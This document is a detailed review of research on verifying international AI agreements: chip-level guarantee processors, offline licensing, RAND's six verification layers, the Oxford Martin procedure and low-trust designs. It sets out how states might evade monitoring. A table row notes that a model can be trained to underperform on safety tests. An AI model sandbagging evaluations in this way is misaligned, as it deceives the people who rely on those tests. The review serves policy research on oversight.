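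If all the approvers had to sign every extension of the rules, any one could shut down the world's AI chips by refusing. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest requiring fewer signatures to extend existing rules. But with three approvers and a majority requirement, two could make demands on the third by threatening to let the rules expire. If one signature were enough, a state could publicly agree to stricter rules, then secretly extend the old ones and keep using them in a hidden data centre. One remedy is for devices to attest which version they run, although a state could claim that some of its chips were lost. Another is to keep each approver's signing key in a device that cannot sign two conflicting versions, which Aarne and Petrie leave for further research.

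### Agreements the hardware might support

The studies describe many possible agreements, some of them frankly speculative.

| Aim | What the devices would do | Main difficulty, according to the studies |
|---|---|---|
| Limit large training runs | Verify or enforce a cap on FLOP | Better algorithms get more capability from the same compute |
| Require safety tests | Show that an agreed test ran on one set of weights, and report the result | Developers can train a model to underperform on tests |
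| Control deployment | Let a model run only on approved devices with its safeguards in place | A device cannot tell what people do with the answers |
| Restrain military AI | Verify the constraints programmed into a drone, for example | The owner might swap the chip for an unrestricted one in a war |
| Preserve the balance of power | Require several states to approve major training runs | The leading state gives up much of its advantage |

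A leading state could also use controlled deployment to share a model with a rival, which would run it on sealed devices in its own territory. The rival would have private access that nobody could withdraw, and the developer would know that the rival could not copy the weights or remove the safeguards.

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model of two rival blocs to ask when an agreement would last. They set the value of keeping it at 1 and the value of losing a race, or of a catastrophe, at 0. Let U be the value of winning the race, q the chance that an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe, and w the chance that the first side to defect wins if there is no catastrophe. Neither side gains by defecting as long as

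U × (1 − q) × w < 1

If winning is worth 1.5 times as much as the agreement and the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent, w must stay below 0.74. If winning is worth twice as much, the limit falls to 0.56. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on how much winning is worth, which nobody can measure.

In the model, verification without enforcement has an unexpected advantage. When devices only report, a state that detects cheating can abandon the limits at once, which keeps the cheater's chance of winning near one half. When devices enforce the rules, a state that finds a way around them pulls ahead while its rivals' chips are still restricted, and it could veto new rules that would lift those restrictions. Aarne and Petrie conclude that an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable, provided that reporting alone is enough to deal with the risks.

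### Offline licensing

A chip can also restrict its owner without recording anything about the work. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a firmware version of offline licensing, in which the chip needs a licence from an authority to keep running. The authority can disable a chip by letting its licence expire. Petrie and colleagues point out that an owner could block a shutdown signal but cannot forge a licence. Petrie estimates that existing chips could support the scheme within a year if they can verify their firmware, prevent a return to older versions and store data securely when the power is off. These features are fairly common, though a well-timed voltage disturbance can sometimes defeat the firmware check. A valid licence doesn't show what the chip computed, so the authority needs other evidence to decide whether to renew it. Petrie and Aarne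 suggest making renewal depend on proof that earlier work obeyed the rules. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls flexHEGs conceptual and recommends pursuing offline licensing in parallel, to reduce risks sooner and prepare for stronger controls.

### The case for checking at the chip

The best argument for these designs is that their evidence comes directly from the computation, whereas electricity use gives only a rough estimate and interviews depend on employees being honest. A receipt from a secure guarantee processor would record how much computation went into a particular model, and could link a test result to that model's exact weights. The same hardware could help establish all four kinds of fact that an agreement may depend on.

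Building the check into or around the chip could also make it automatic. Rivals would not have to find an inspector whom both trust with their most valuable code, because the devices would release only the agreed conclusion. Governments could respond to a new danger by signing new rules instead of negotiating another treaty. A stolen chip would still block forbidden work as long as its enclosure held, so enforcement would work even against people who do not fear punishment. Shavit's estimate of 232 inspectors is for a different design, but it suggests how small the staff might be when chips keep their own records.

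In Dalrymple's original concept, flawless devices would enforce the rules on their own without reporting to anyone, and no authority would need to know where they were. Petrie and colleagues now judge this infeasible, at least for early versions, because some rules are too vague for a device to check and nobody could justify complete trust in untested hardware. Inspectors would therefore have to examine some devices for tampering, which would require a register of owners and locations.

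### New hardware and old chips

Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to build the check into all leading chip designs. Older chips would then remain useful for frontier training for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. A programme that began at the end of 2026 would therefore finish displacing unmonitored chips sometime between about September 2030 and late 2034. Petrie and Aarne wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, to cover the data centres that companies planned to build before 2030.

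They propose starting with less secure versions. Engineers could put a guarantee processor in a spare expansion slot, replace the network controller, or change the firmware of parts already in the server. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures a chip's power use from outside, and Petrie and colleagues report that developers have used existing confidential computing to run a secret test on a secret model. These examples show that parts of the idea work, but not that a complete device could resist attack by a state. Retrofitted parts are also easier to separate from the chip, which makes these faster options less secure. If even these versions arrive too late, Petrie and colleagues would rely on inspections, intelligence and rewards for whistleblowers.

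Many chips already in use will never have the new features. Shavit accepts that, because of them, the system cannot reliably detect training runs below a certain size, but expects them to matter less as newer chips become faster. Aarne and Petrie would register them, inspect the places that hold them and recall some for modification. They argue that governing the frontier is enough, because whoever has the most compute will also have the most capable models and can use them to defend against others. This holds only if defence keeps up, since having better models does not help if a fixed level of capability is dangerous enough by itself.

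### Evasion within the rules

A prover could also stay within the limits on each device and still build a forbidden system. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a mixture of experts, a model made of several networks that each handle certain inputs. If a developer trains each network as a separate project, every run may stay below the threshold. The networks need to exchange so little data that no guarantee processor would detect that they are parts of one system. Petrie and colleagues respond that a system built from smaller networks is less capable, so negotiators could set the limits lower. Regulators could also require reports on each run and look for many similar runs taking place at the same time.

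### A monitor that can also block

Hardware that can stop a dangerous training run can also stop any other computation its controllers dislike. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a global system for controlling compute would have significant potential for abuse. A government that issued licences could disable a critic's chips, and a group of states could write rules that held back a competitor.

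The studies propose several protections. Devices that only verify would give governments no new power to block anything, and owners could see each request for information and refuse unlawful ones. Where devices enforce rules, requiring several states' signatures would stop any one state from writing rules for its own benefit. The basic set of permitted workloads would work like a bill of rights, and the hardware would go only into specialised AI chips, not phones or personal computers. Aarne and Petrie add that governments would accept such a system only if they thought AI was as dangerous as nuclear technology, in which case they would probably impose some form of control anyway.

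These protections are strongest against a single state that tries to misuse the system. They do less for a small country without a signature, or for citizens whose rights none of the approvers wants to protect. Rules that limit future rules might help, but Petrie and colleagues doubt that early devices could enforce them or that those in power would agree to limit themselves. The basic permissions are also very hard to build, because nobody could reliably force owners to install a fix for a mistake in the first version. Verification without enforcement avoids most of these dangers, but it leaves governments to punish violations by other means.

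## RAND's six layers

Verification that relies on one kind of device fails everywhere once an opponent learns to defeat that device. Baker and colleagues therefore spread verification over six layers. One uses security features inside the AI chips, two use devices outside the chips, and three rely on the people who build and run AI systems. Each layer includes a method for all four of the RAND questions. The paper claims that any one layer, fully built, could verify compliance by itself.

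### Scope and method

The layers cover only large-scale computing, the work of thousands of chips over several months. The chips may be in many places as long as one organisation controls them. A much lower limit would also cover consumer equipment, since a hundred high-end gaming processors have about the computing power of 33 H100s. However, Baker and colleagues concede that a dangerous model might do harm even when run on a small scale. They also doubt that any agreement could keep a given amount of computation out of reach forever, so they see verification as a way to monitor the frontier while societies prepare defences.

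The RAND team began with the IAEA's practice of asking whether a state's declaration is correct and whether it is complete. They made correctness question 1A, split completeness into 2A and 2B, and added 1B. Then they collected possible mechanisms from AI proposals and arms control, and considered how a determined major government would get around each one. They revised each mechanism and repeated the exercise until going further would have required a separate research project. They also interviewed 18 people, including specialists in computer security, hardware, machine learning and international relations. The interviewees pointed out errors or answered narrow technical questions.

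The paper has not had formal peer review, and its authors did not build or attack the mechanisms. They call a mechanism plausible when they could outline a defence against every evasion they had identified.

A verification system is roughly as strong as its weakest answer to the four questions, because a cheating state will look for the question where it runs the least risk. The three technical layers combine several mechanisms to cover all four.

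| Layer | 1A: Are declared uses accurate? | 1B: Do they have the required properties? | 2A: Is all use of known data centres accounted for? | 2B: Are there hidden data centres? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip security features | Certificates signed by the chips | Tests on the prover's own chips | A complete set of certificates | Sealed chips that refuse forbidden work |
| Network taps with analysis | Comparison of recorded traffic with the declared workload | Tests on separate, trusted chips | A search for traffic that no declaration explains | Tracking of chips from factory to destruction |
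| Analog sensors with analysis | Partial re-execution | Tests on separate, trusted chips | Comparison of power readings with declared work | Sealed servers that refuse forbidden work |

The two off-chip layers could swap their answers to 2B. The three personnel layers each apply a single method to all four questions.

### On-chip features and network taps

The on-chip layer monitors the code and data inside the chip. It depends on secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software. That software would record each workload and sign a certificate, a form of attestation, stating which code and data produced which result. The chip would also count the certificates it issues, in storage the owner cannot alter, so that the owner could not delete one unnoticed.

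This layer offers the clearest view of the computation, because the verifier does not have to infer it from outside. But the same chip runs the workload and certifies it, and chipmakers have commercial reasons to put speed before security. Baker and colleagues call the record of such features mixed at best. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module with a high security certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and AMD's confidential computing and related protection technologies. Owners usually cannot fix a flaw in the hardware itself, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

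The network-tap layer observes the traffic between chips or servers, and the RAND paper counts flexHEGs as part of it. Engineers could add some taps to chips already in use and design them purely for security. But the strongest taps would require manufacturers to redesign proprietary connections between chips. Nobody has yet worked out how to prove from traffic that a cluster ran only what its owner declared.

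### Analog sensors and compute accounting

Analog sensors measure physical quantities such as electricity use, temperature and electromagnetic emissions. A power meter can support compute accounting, the answer to question 2A, but it cannot identify a model.

First, the verifier estimates the computation performed, converting energy into FLOP as in remote energy monitoring but with meters inside the data centre.

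Next, the prover declares its workloads and makes the code, data and intermediate results available to a small trusted cluster. The verifier supplies and operates the machines, while the prover controls what information leaves the building. The cluster re-executes a random sample of the declared work, and the verifier counts the operations that the whole workload needed. Finally, the verifier subtracts:

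unexplained computation = computation performed − confirmed declared computation

Suppose, using invented readings, that 10,000 H100s run for 100 days and draw an average of 600 watts each. They use about 5.2 × 10^13 joules. If they perform 6.7 × 10^11 FLOP per joule, the estimated total is 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. With an assumed margin of error of 10 per cent either way, the true total could be anywhere from 3.15 × 10^25 to 3.85 × 10^25 FLOP.

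A prover at the top of that range could declare only 3.15 × 10^25 FLOP. Every declared workload would be genuine and pass re-execution, and the declared total would agree with the meters. The remaining 7 × 10^24 FLOP could have gone into a forbidden model. That is about 22 times the computation Shavit gives for GPT-3, and roughly what 2,000 of the site's chips do in 100 days. With a 10 per cent margin, a prover at a site this size could therefore hide something close to large-scale use as the RAND paper defines it. At a site with 100,000 chips, the prover could hide ten times as much.

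If the verifier demanded that declarations reach the top of the range, an honest prover that had performed exactly 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP would fall 3.5 × 10^24 short and look guilty. Baker and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest that the verifier could help honest provers run their chips at the assumed efficiency. The verifier might charge for this help, since greater efficiency would lower the provers' power bills.

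### Why the margin is hard to narrow

The number of FLOP per joule depends on the number format, how much data the chip moves, its clock speed and how well the building cools it. Meta's engineers saw throughput vary by 1 to 2 per cent with the time of day when they trained Llama 3. Training software also repeats some calculations because repeating them can be faster than storing and retrieving the results. The hardware then performs more operations than the declared model requires, and a prover could pass off forbidden work as these repetitions unless the agreement caps them.

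Even accurate meter readings may fit more than one explanation. In an example from the RAND paper, one server's readings fit either 100 FLOP of workload A or 200 FLOP of workload B, while a second server's readings fit either 200 FLOP of A or 100 FLOP of B. A prover could claim the 100 FLOP option for both servers after actually running the 200 FLOP option on both, which would hide half the work. Under the proposed fix, the verifier would reject the claimed combination as inefficient, because an honest owner would have assigned each workload to the server that did it better.

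Later measurements suggest that power readings alone are a weak check. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated the most hidden computation that a power record cannot rule out, as a share of declared capacity. Using measurements on Nvidia A100 chips, they found a worst case of 1.16, more than the entire declared capacity. An adversary who arranged the work to match the expected energy use could hide at least 0.41. The worst case fell to 0.059 when the prover faced further restrictions and the verifier could re-run declared work under the operating conditions it had observed.

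The 10,000 H100s in the illustration could perform 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days at full speed. If the A100 results applied to them, a share of 0.41 would be 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, as much as the whole reading, and a share of 0.059 would be about 5 × 10^24 FLOP. So the invented margin of 10 per cent assumes conditions close to the best that Kimpson and colleagues found. Their results support RAND's decision to combine sensors with re-execution, and show how much less effective the layer is if the re-execution is unreliable.

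Baker and colleagues describe two other ways to do the accounting. In one, meters show only how many hours the chips were active, and the verifier works out how many hours the declared work should have taken:

chip-hours explained = declared FLOP ÷ (full-speed FLOP per hour × best achievable share of full speed)

In the illustration, the chips were active for 24 million chip-hours. If good engineers could reach 45 per cent of full speed, the declared 3.15 × 10^25 FLOP would account for 19.4 million of them. The other 4.6 million might come from a hidden run or from poor engineering. The remaining option is to compare the detailed pattern of power use over time with the pattern the declared workload should produce. A verifier could use this alongside the chip-hour count, because a secret efficiency improvement might also change the pattern.

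### Padding the accounts

A prover that can't hide computation from the meters can declare fake work to account for it. It might claim to have run the same job more often than it did, or declare code containing calculations its chips never performed. It might also submit "training" code that copies finished weights out of the data instead of calculating them. Re-execution would then give the right result even though the declared training never took place.

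The verifier could look for duplicate jobs, require training data in a random order and check that the code has the structure of ordinary training. Baker and colleagues consider unused calculations the hardest kind of padding to detect. Researchers have done only limited testing of some of the defences against false training records, and new attacks may get past all of them. Inference is easier in one respect, because an exact comparison appears possible. The paper identifies six reasons why repeated inference might give different results and a remedy for each, such as recording the random seeds and calculating with whole numbers.

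Finer measurement would reduce the error, but metering every data-centre AI chip could require making and installing millions of devices. According to *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026), external meters can be more accurate than the power sensors on the chips' circuit boards, but they need dedicated equipment and do not scale easily to large clusters. A verifier who distrusts the prover's chips can hardly rely on those onboard sensors. Inspectors would also have to look for hidden cables and unmetered generators.

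This layer is attractive because simple sensors can be added to existing equipment without interfering with its work. Baker and colleagues think off-chip methods are best suited to the early years of an agreement, when a small share of undeclared computing may not matter much. As the computation needed for a dangerous model falls, the same percentage error becomes more serious.

### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

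The personnel layers depend on how hard it is for a large group to keep a secret. The papers that introduced GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemini list 287, 529 and 1,254 contributors. They probably leave out many others who would notice some violations, such as maintenance crews and suppliers' staff. An engineer may know that a declaration misstates the training data (1A) or that someone altered the test results (1B). A cluster manager might notice an undeclared job (2A), and a builder might know the location of a secret site (2B).

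A formal whistleblower programme would have to work even in a state that watches its employees closely. Baker and colleagues propose that the prover regularly send relevant staff to a nearby building under the verifier's control. All visits would last the same amount of time, so that nobody attracts attention by staying to talk. Employees could read the parts of the declaration that concern their own work, on a computer whose screen neither side's guards can see. Even those who don't know of any violation could then recognise that the declaration contradicts what they did.

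Money and asylum could encourage people to speak. The US Securities and Exchange Commission awarded $600 million to whistleblowers in 2023. A programme could discourage false accusations by paying only for reports that others can confirm. A company as large as the chipmaker TSMC, which has about 100,000 employees, could not send everyone to speak to the verifier, so the verifier would have to make sure that the prover had not left out the people who knew most.

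Interviews are meant for employees who would not volunteer the truth. Inspectors would ask staff questions that both sides had agreed on in advance and look for inconsistencies in the answers. Accomplices who lie well could defeat this. Better lie detection might help, but Baker and colleagues advise against developing it because governments could abuse it.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) rate the feasibility of both whistleblower programmes and interviews as high, and say both could be ready in less than a year. They propose holding the interviews in neutral places and guaranteeing participants' safety. The rating covers how readily states could set these programmes up, not how many violations they would catch.

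National intelligence agencies would use informants, intercepted communications and hacking. Governments already have these capabilities and can use them without the prover's permission. Smaller countries could rely on the United States and China each having an interest in catching the other cheating. But a third country can't easily check what an intelligence agency tells it, and spying is more hostile than an agreed inspection.

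All three layers are weaker if few people know about a violation. A state could use a small, carefully chosen team and keep it under surveillance, and automation may reduce the number of engineers it needs. Baker and colleagues expect some people to remain involved, including managers and the people who build and maintain data centres. They also suggest requiring AI systems that do engineering work to report violations, as human engineers might. A government could remove that behaviour, but the people who removed it would be potential whistleblowers.

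The RAND paper lists satellite images, financial audits and inspections of suspected sites among 15 supplementary methods, which it does not count as layers because they are too narrow or too easy to evade. They can still make cheating riskier. For example, a state that built a data centre underwater to escape satellites might have to hire one of the few companies with experience in such work, and an employee could reveal the project. Wasil and colleagues give several of these methods a central place.

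### Could one layer do the whole job?

Redundancy helps only if the layers do not fail together. Suppose each of the three personnel layers has a 30 per cent chance of missing a violation. The chance that all three miss it is 2.7 per cent (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3) if their failures are independent, but still 30 per cent if they always fail together. A loyal, isolated team would cause such joint failures, because whistleblower programmes, interviews and human informants all rely on the same employees. If every member of the team kept the secret, only intercepted messages and hacking might reveal it.

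The technical layers also share parts. Both off-chip layers need trusted machines to run safety tests and analyse their records, and the verifier may also use such machines to check on-chip certificates. A back door in a shared cluster could therefore corrupt two or three layers. The verifier may also want the same type of chip as the prover to repeat the prover's work accurately, so a dishonest chipmaker could undermine both the certificates and the re-execution. Baker and colleagues would have the prover convert its code to run on the verifier's own hardware as a further check.

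One layer sometimes interferes with another. Confidential computing can encrypt the traffic between chips, which makes network taps useless unless the prover shares the keys. Stronger security around AI systems also makes it harder for intelligence agencies to hack them.

Redundancy is weakest for hidden data centres. Taps and meters work only in buildings where somebody has installed them, so all three technical layers depend on controlling chips or servers as they leave the factory. Sealed chips work only after somebody has found the factories, and perhaps the older clusters too. Baker and colleagues expect that search to rely mostly on people and satellite images, and acknowledge that the seals are only partly redundant with the other layers.

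The layers can also strengthen one another. To defeat a secure chip, a state may need specialists to find a flaw and technicians to tamper with the hardware, and any of them might reveal the effort. An academic interviewed for the paper estimated that the United States has 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students. The claim that the layers are independent is most convincing for known data centres, where a signed certificate, a traffic record, a power reading and an engineer's testimony are different kinds of evidence. For hidden data centres, the six layers amount to tracking hardware and finding people willing to disclose what they know.

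### Limits and guardrails

Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually build all six layers, but that a determined prover could probably circumvent the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on a list of open problems. A government that signed an agreement now would therefore rely mainly on the three personnel layers, whose effectiveness is unclear, according to the paper.

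The paper also warns that verification can expose secrets, slow innovation and concentrate power. It proposes exempting smaller computing projects from verification and keeping models, data and code on systems that release only a small amount of information, perhaps just a pass or a fail. Both sides would examine the designs of taps and sensors and take random samples apart. The devices could stay off the internet to prevent anyone from using them to send out stolen data or sabotage many machines at once. If chips or servers can block forbidden work, several parties should have to approve any use of that power. In a milder version, the prover would issue the licences its chips need to keep running, and the verifier would see each licence but could not refuse it.

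Verifiers also need a procedure for doubtful findings, because sensors with a margin of error will sometimes make honest provers look suspicious. Baker and colleagues would have the verifier first request clarification, then investigate the particular site or staff more closely, and only later ask for more intrusive access. In an extreme case, the verifier could demand that the prover switch off some or all of its clusters during the investigation. This would stop a violation at known sites, but at a high economic cost to a prover that may be innocent.

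## The Oxford Martin report: verification under pessimistic assumptions

RAND's layers cover only large-scale computing. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) addresses a harder situation, in which small data centres also matter and armed forces use AI for work they want to hide. It also covers a wider range of agreements, from sharing research to limiting weapons.

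The 27 authors reviewed the literature and held informal conversations across several disciplines, but did not build or test any equipment. Each contributed ideas or writing but does not necessarily agree with every claim. Some also helped write other designs. Onni Aarne co-wrote all three flexHEG studies, and Aaron Scher worked on both MIRI's catalogue of mechanisms and its draft agreement. Conclusions that these designs share are therefore not fully independent.

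### Four pessimistic assumptions

Harack and colleagues assume that developers can train a large model across many distant data centres almost as efficiently as in one. A rule that covered only the largest data centres would then be easy to evade. They note that Google had already trained a Gemini model at several sites, and that calculations by Scher and Thiergart make efficient distributed training hard to rule out.

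A violator could split a forbidden training run into a thousand small jobs. Harack and colleagues reply that the verifier could test a random sample of small jobs. If it tests 1 per cent of them, the chance that it picks at least one of the thousand is 1 − 0.99^1000, or more than 99.99 per cent. If it tests only one job in a thousand, the chance falls to 63 per cent. The verifier must also be able to tell that jobs at different sites and times belong to the same model.

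The Oxford Martin report also assumes that algorithms may improve rapidly, so that the same amount of computation yields a much more capable model. Algorithmic progress has been fast, and a plan that relied on it stopping would fail if it continued.

The other two assumptions are political ones: that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that future treaties may have to regulate even that work in detail. Most earlier proposals dealt with civilian AI. Harack and colleagues reason that a method that could reassure an army would usually protect a company's secrets too.

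A plan that works under all four assumptions should also work if conditions turn out to be easier. However, the assumptions are not pessimistic about government cooperation. The plan needs states to pay for equipment and admit inspectors, and Harack and colleagues acknowledge that most AI computation will remain unverifiable if states lack the political will to do this.

### Five families of agreement

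Harack and colleagues sort possible agreements by what a verifier would need to check. Regulation has two rows in the table because its prospects differ so much between data centres and weapons.

| Family | Example | What the parties would combine | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer knowledge | Share findings about AI risks | Replication of results, access to staff and records, and controls on the receiving state's staff and computers | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, on the same condition |
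| Transfer resources | Share AI chips | A chip registry, supply-chain checks and inspection of the receiving state's data centres | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, on the same condition |
| Pool resources | Run a joint project | A shared institution that reports to its members, rules inside the project and safeguards against diversion | Yes | Yes |
| Prepare for emergencies | Detect dangerous computation and respond to it | Checks on what data centres compute | No | Maybe |
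| Regulate data centres | Set rules for training and using models | Hash commitments, inspected and monitored buildings, and a neutral data centre for tests | No | Yes |
| Regulate weapons | Set rules for AI-enabled weapons | Joint inspection of devices, and checks on the models installed in them | Very limited | Limited |

Pooling resources is the easiest family of approaches. Governments often set up joint institutions, which normally give members enough information to see that nobody is misusing the common resources. The European Coal and Steel Community did this after the Second World War for industries central to its members' security.

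The main difficulty when one state gives another knowledge or chips is that the sender can't be sure how the receiver will use them. The receiver may also distrust what it is given. When the United States considered giving Pakistan technology to secure its nuclear arsenal, the Pakistani government feared that the United States could use it to disable the weapons. No method available at the time could determine whether this was possible.

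Regulation is the hardest family to verify, especially when it covers weapons. Inspectors can return to a data centre, but drones and missiles move, and their owners want to conceal where they are and how they behave. Harack and colleagues expect that even five years of work would allow only limited verification of such weapons.

Harack and colleagues rely mainly on hardware to verify rules on computation. Satellites and spies would help catch false declarations, but they can't reliably reveal what chips compute. In a high-stakes agreement, the prover could also keep anyone who had seen a violation away from interviewers. Harack and colleagues therefore don't want an agreement to depend on people alone. RAND's personnel layers, by contrast, are meant to be able to verify compliance by themselves.

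### The three findings

Harack and colleagues report three primary findings:

1. Verifying many international AI agreements appears possible without speculative advances in technology. Existing hardware is enough for some agreements, while others need major investment in developing and installing verification infrastructure. States could probably verify rules on developing and deploying AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme would require narrow-purpose verification hardware in data centres, and a data centre that both sides have verified and that can run tests without exposing private data.
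2. A combination of technical and political barriers is likely to limit agreement on some AI activities. Detailed rules for mobile AI-enabled devices in sensitive fields, such as weapons, face severe political challenges.
3. Action in the near term, including research and development and changes in state policy, can improve the prospects for later agreements by reducing costs and security concerns.

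Despite the first finding, the table gives "no" for whether states could verify limits on training today. Many of the necessary parts exist, including hash commitments and the confidential computing features in Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips, but nobody has assembled them into a system that rival states could trust. Engineers would still have to develop network hardware that commits to all the traffic passing through it and make a data centre secure against attack by a state.

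New off-chip mechanisms might take as little as several months of focused work to design, build and deploy, while a new feature inside the AI chip would take several years. For rules on data centres, Harack and colleagues expect serious work would have to start at least a year, and perhaps a few years, before full-scale verification. They note that American engineers began developing equipment to check Soviet missiles years before the two governments signed the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

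### Proving that something has not happened

A state can prove it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but proving that it lacks one may take a great deal of evidence of various kinds. Harack and colleagues call this the asymmetric burden of proof. For example, a state can give a convincing account of what one research team has done all year, but it can hardly show that no other team is doing forbidden work. It can show inspectors a law against such work, but it cannot show that no official has secretly ordered someone to ignore that law.

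The same difficulty arises inside a known building. A prover who claims that data can leave a data centre only through monitored cables must show that no other device inside can transmit a signal, and that nobody could bring one in. This becomes harder to show as transmitters get smaller.

Verifiers can reduce the burden by checking declarations and searching separately for omissions, as in RAND's four questions. They can also use compute accounting, since capacity used for confirmed work is not available for forbidden work.

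Harack and colleagues imagine a perfect system that covers 80 per cent of a prover's hardware. If the prover owns 100,000 H100s, the system leaves out 20,000. At 40 per cent of full speed, those chips could perform about 7 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, twice as much as the training run in the opening example. Whether that is acceptable depends on the agreement's purpose, and Harack and colleagues give no general answer.

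The accounting fails if the prover has made chips in secret. Harack and colleagues argue that a state can't use the same money or engineers twice, so a large known chip industry leaves less for a hidden one. This helps with a rough estimate of hidden production, but it can't prove that no hidden facility exists.

### From declaration to verdict

For rules on data centres, Harack and colleagues try to come close to an ideal they call verifiable confidential computing. The prover would keep its computations secret but could later prove exactly what it had run. If an agreement forbade developers to train models on detailed instructions for making biological weapons, for example, a developer could use such a proof to show that it had complied.

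The prover, which owns and operates the data centre, first declares the site and its equipment. The verifier's inspectors compare the building, machines and connections with the declaration. The two sides then install cameras and other sensors that can detect tampering but cannot read the computations. Inspectors return when the prover wants to replace equipment, for random checks, and when the verifier demands a visit.

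During training, equipment at the site makes hash commitments to the code, the training data and the results. The AI chips could make these commitments with their confidential computing features, or network hardware could save a full copy of the traffic for the prover and send only the commitments to the verifier. The parties could also use both methods. A monitored boundary, which Harack and colleagues call a digital perimeter, would prevent data from entering or leaving unnoticed.

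Later, the prover sends the encrypted training records to a neutral data centre. A third country or an international institution runs it, and both the prover and the verifier inspect and monitor it. In normal operation, nothing enters or leaves unless both agree. Computers there check the records against the earlier commitments to confirm that the prover supplied the data it actually used.

The verifier then contributes its tests, parts of which stay secret because a test about biological weapons may itself contain dangerous knowledge, and a prover who knew its contents could prepare records that pass. Both sides review the code that will run, and the computers check the training data for forbidden material. Only the result leaves the neutral data centre, and both sides receive it. In this example, it would be whether the data complied with the rule. The facility then deletes the prover's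 records in a way both sides can verify.

If the result is unclear, human assessors could examine some of the material inside the facility. They would report each judgement only as a yes or no, perhaps with a flag visible from outside. Because assessors would remember what they read, Harack and colleagues suggest banning them from working for any state or major AI company for several years. In extreme cases, assessors might have to live in an isolated facility for years, though the researchers consider this unworkable in most situations.

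The parties could also give the prover a reason to resolve doubts quickly. Hardware would encrypt a finished model with two keys, one from each side, and the developer could not use the model until the verifier released its key. Training a large model is expensive, so any delay would be costly, though a verifier could abuse its power to withhold the key.

### Where the procedure could fail

Every rule must be testable by computer, unless the parties allow human assessors. Tests for AI systems were still immature in 2025, and Harack and colleagues think the tests must improve enormously before states can depend on them. Models that use the internet, which companies were already selling when the report was written, create another difficulty because they can receive and send data as they work. Harack and colleagues warn that this problem may have no solution.

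The neutral data centre is the greatest uncertainty. States could start building one immediately, but nobody has published a robust solution to its security problems. According to Harack and colleagues, experts do not believe any civilian AI data centre could withstand a serious attack by a state with strong hacking capabilities. They describe developing a neutral data centre, or discovering that it is infeasible, as a major crux for the whole field.

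Both ways of making commitments depend on confidential computing inside that building. Nvidia did not design the feature in its Hopper chips to resist sophisticated physical attacks. Concentrating the most sensitive tests in one building makes it easier to protect the hardware with guards and sensors, but these would not help if the manufacturer had installed a back door. An advanced AI chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and the known ways of mapping them destroy the chip. Inspectors could take apart a sample and find nothing wrong, but the other chips could be different, so the two sides would still have to trust the chips they use.

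For military computing, Harack and colleagues suggest putting chips in a shipping container. Both sides would inspect and seal it, and then the prover would move it to a secret location. Sensors and signed messages would show that nobody had opened it, and a long loss of contact could trigger another inspection. But the verifier might find the container by causing an electromagnetic pulse or a minor earthquake and timing how the container's sensors respond. Shielding and less precise sensors could reduce this risk. Harack and colleagues call the proposal highly speculative, so they address the assumptions about secret military use in much less detail than they do civilian data centres.

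### Harack's 2026 article

*AI Verification* (Harack 2026), which Lawfare published in April, keeps the same basic design but puts more emphasis on how verification could help businesses. Customers could learn exactly which model they are using and whether a company has copied their data. A single system could also show that a company complies with industry standards, domestic law and international agreements, which would lower its costs. If companies installed the equipment for these reasons, a later treaty could build on it.

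Harack also cites a demonstration by the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic. The participants inspected one another's code, then ran it on private data from several organisations without revealing the data. Harack believes companies and oversight bodies could use this approach at scale today. The demonstration is good evidence that the procedure works among willing partners, but it does not show that the hardware would resist a hostile state.

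Harack thinks confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models, but would not rely on it to protect state secrets from the United States or China. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative likewise thinks industry alone is unlikely to achieve the security that states demand in arms control. Harack expects a more complete system to take a few years of research, engineering and policymaking.

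The article is also more explicit about the most extreme risks. The 2025 report deliberately avoided the term "superintelligence", but Harack now gives it as an example of something a state might want to prove it is not building. That proof would have to cover everything the state does, whereas the procedure he describes covers only the computers under inspection.

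## Designs that need no chip trusted by both sides

The Oxford Martin procedure depends on a neutral data centre whose chips both sides must trust. Naci Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, considers such trust close to impossible between rival powers and proposes a system in which each side relies only on processors it made itself. MIRI, where Cankaya works, published the paper on 23 June 2026. It is a working draft, now in version 0.2, and Cankaya asks experts to point out mistakes.

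The argument against a shared chip is that someone could hide a back door in it. Researchers have shown that a factory can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon. This adds no components, and even an electron microscope would be very unlikely to reveal it. Arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides of a nuclear treaty could trust, and according to Cankaya they succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Cankaya therefore recommends that the field give much lower priority to developing AI chips or general-purpose processors that two rivals could both trust.

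Both sides would still have to trust some parts, but these contain no logic that could be programmed to cheat. The main one is the optical splitter, which in its simplest form consists of glass fibres fused together so that light entering one leaves through several. Inspectors can check it with a microscope. Other parts let light travel in only one direction or enclose equipment so that signals cannot escape.

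### What the system has to record

Cankaya assumes a worst case in which the prover is a government working with all its domestic companies to secretly break the agreement, and the verifier is another such alliance that wants to steal the prover's models and data.

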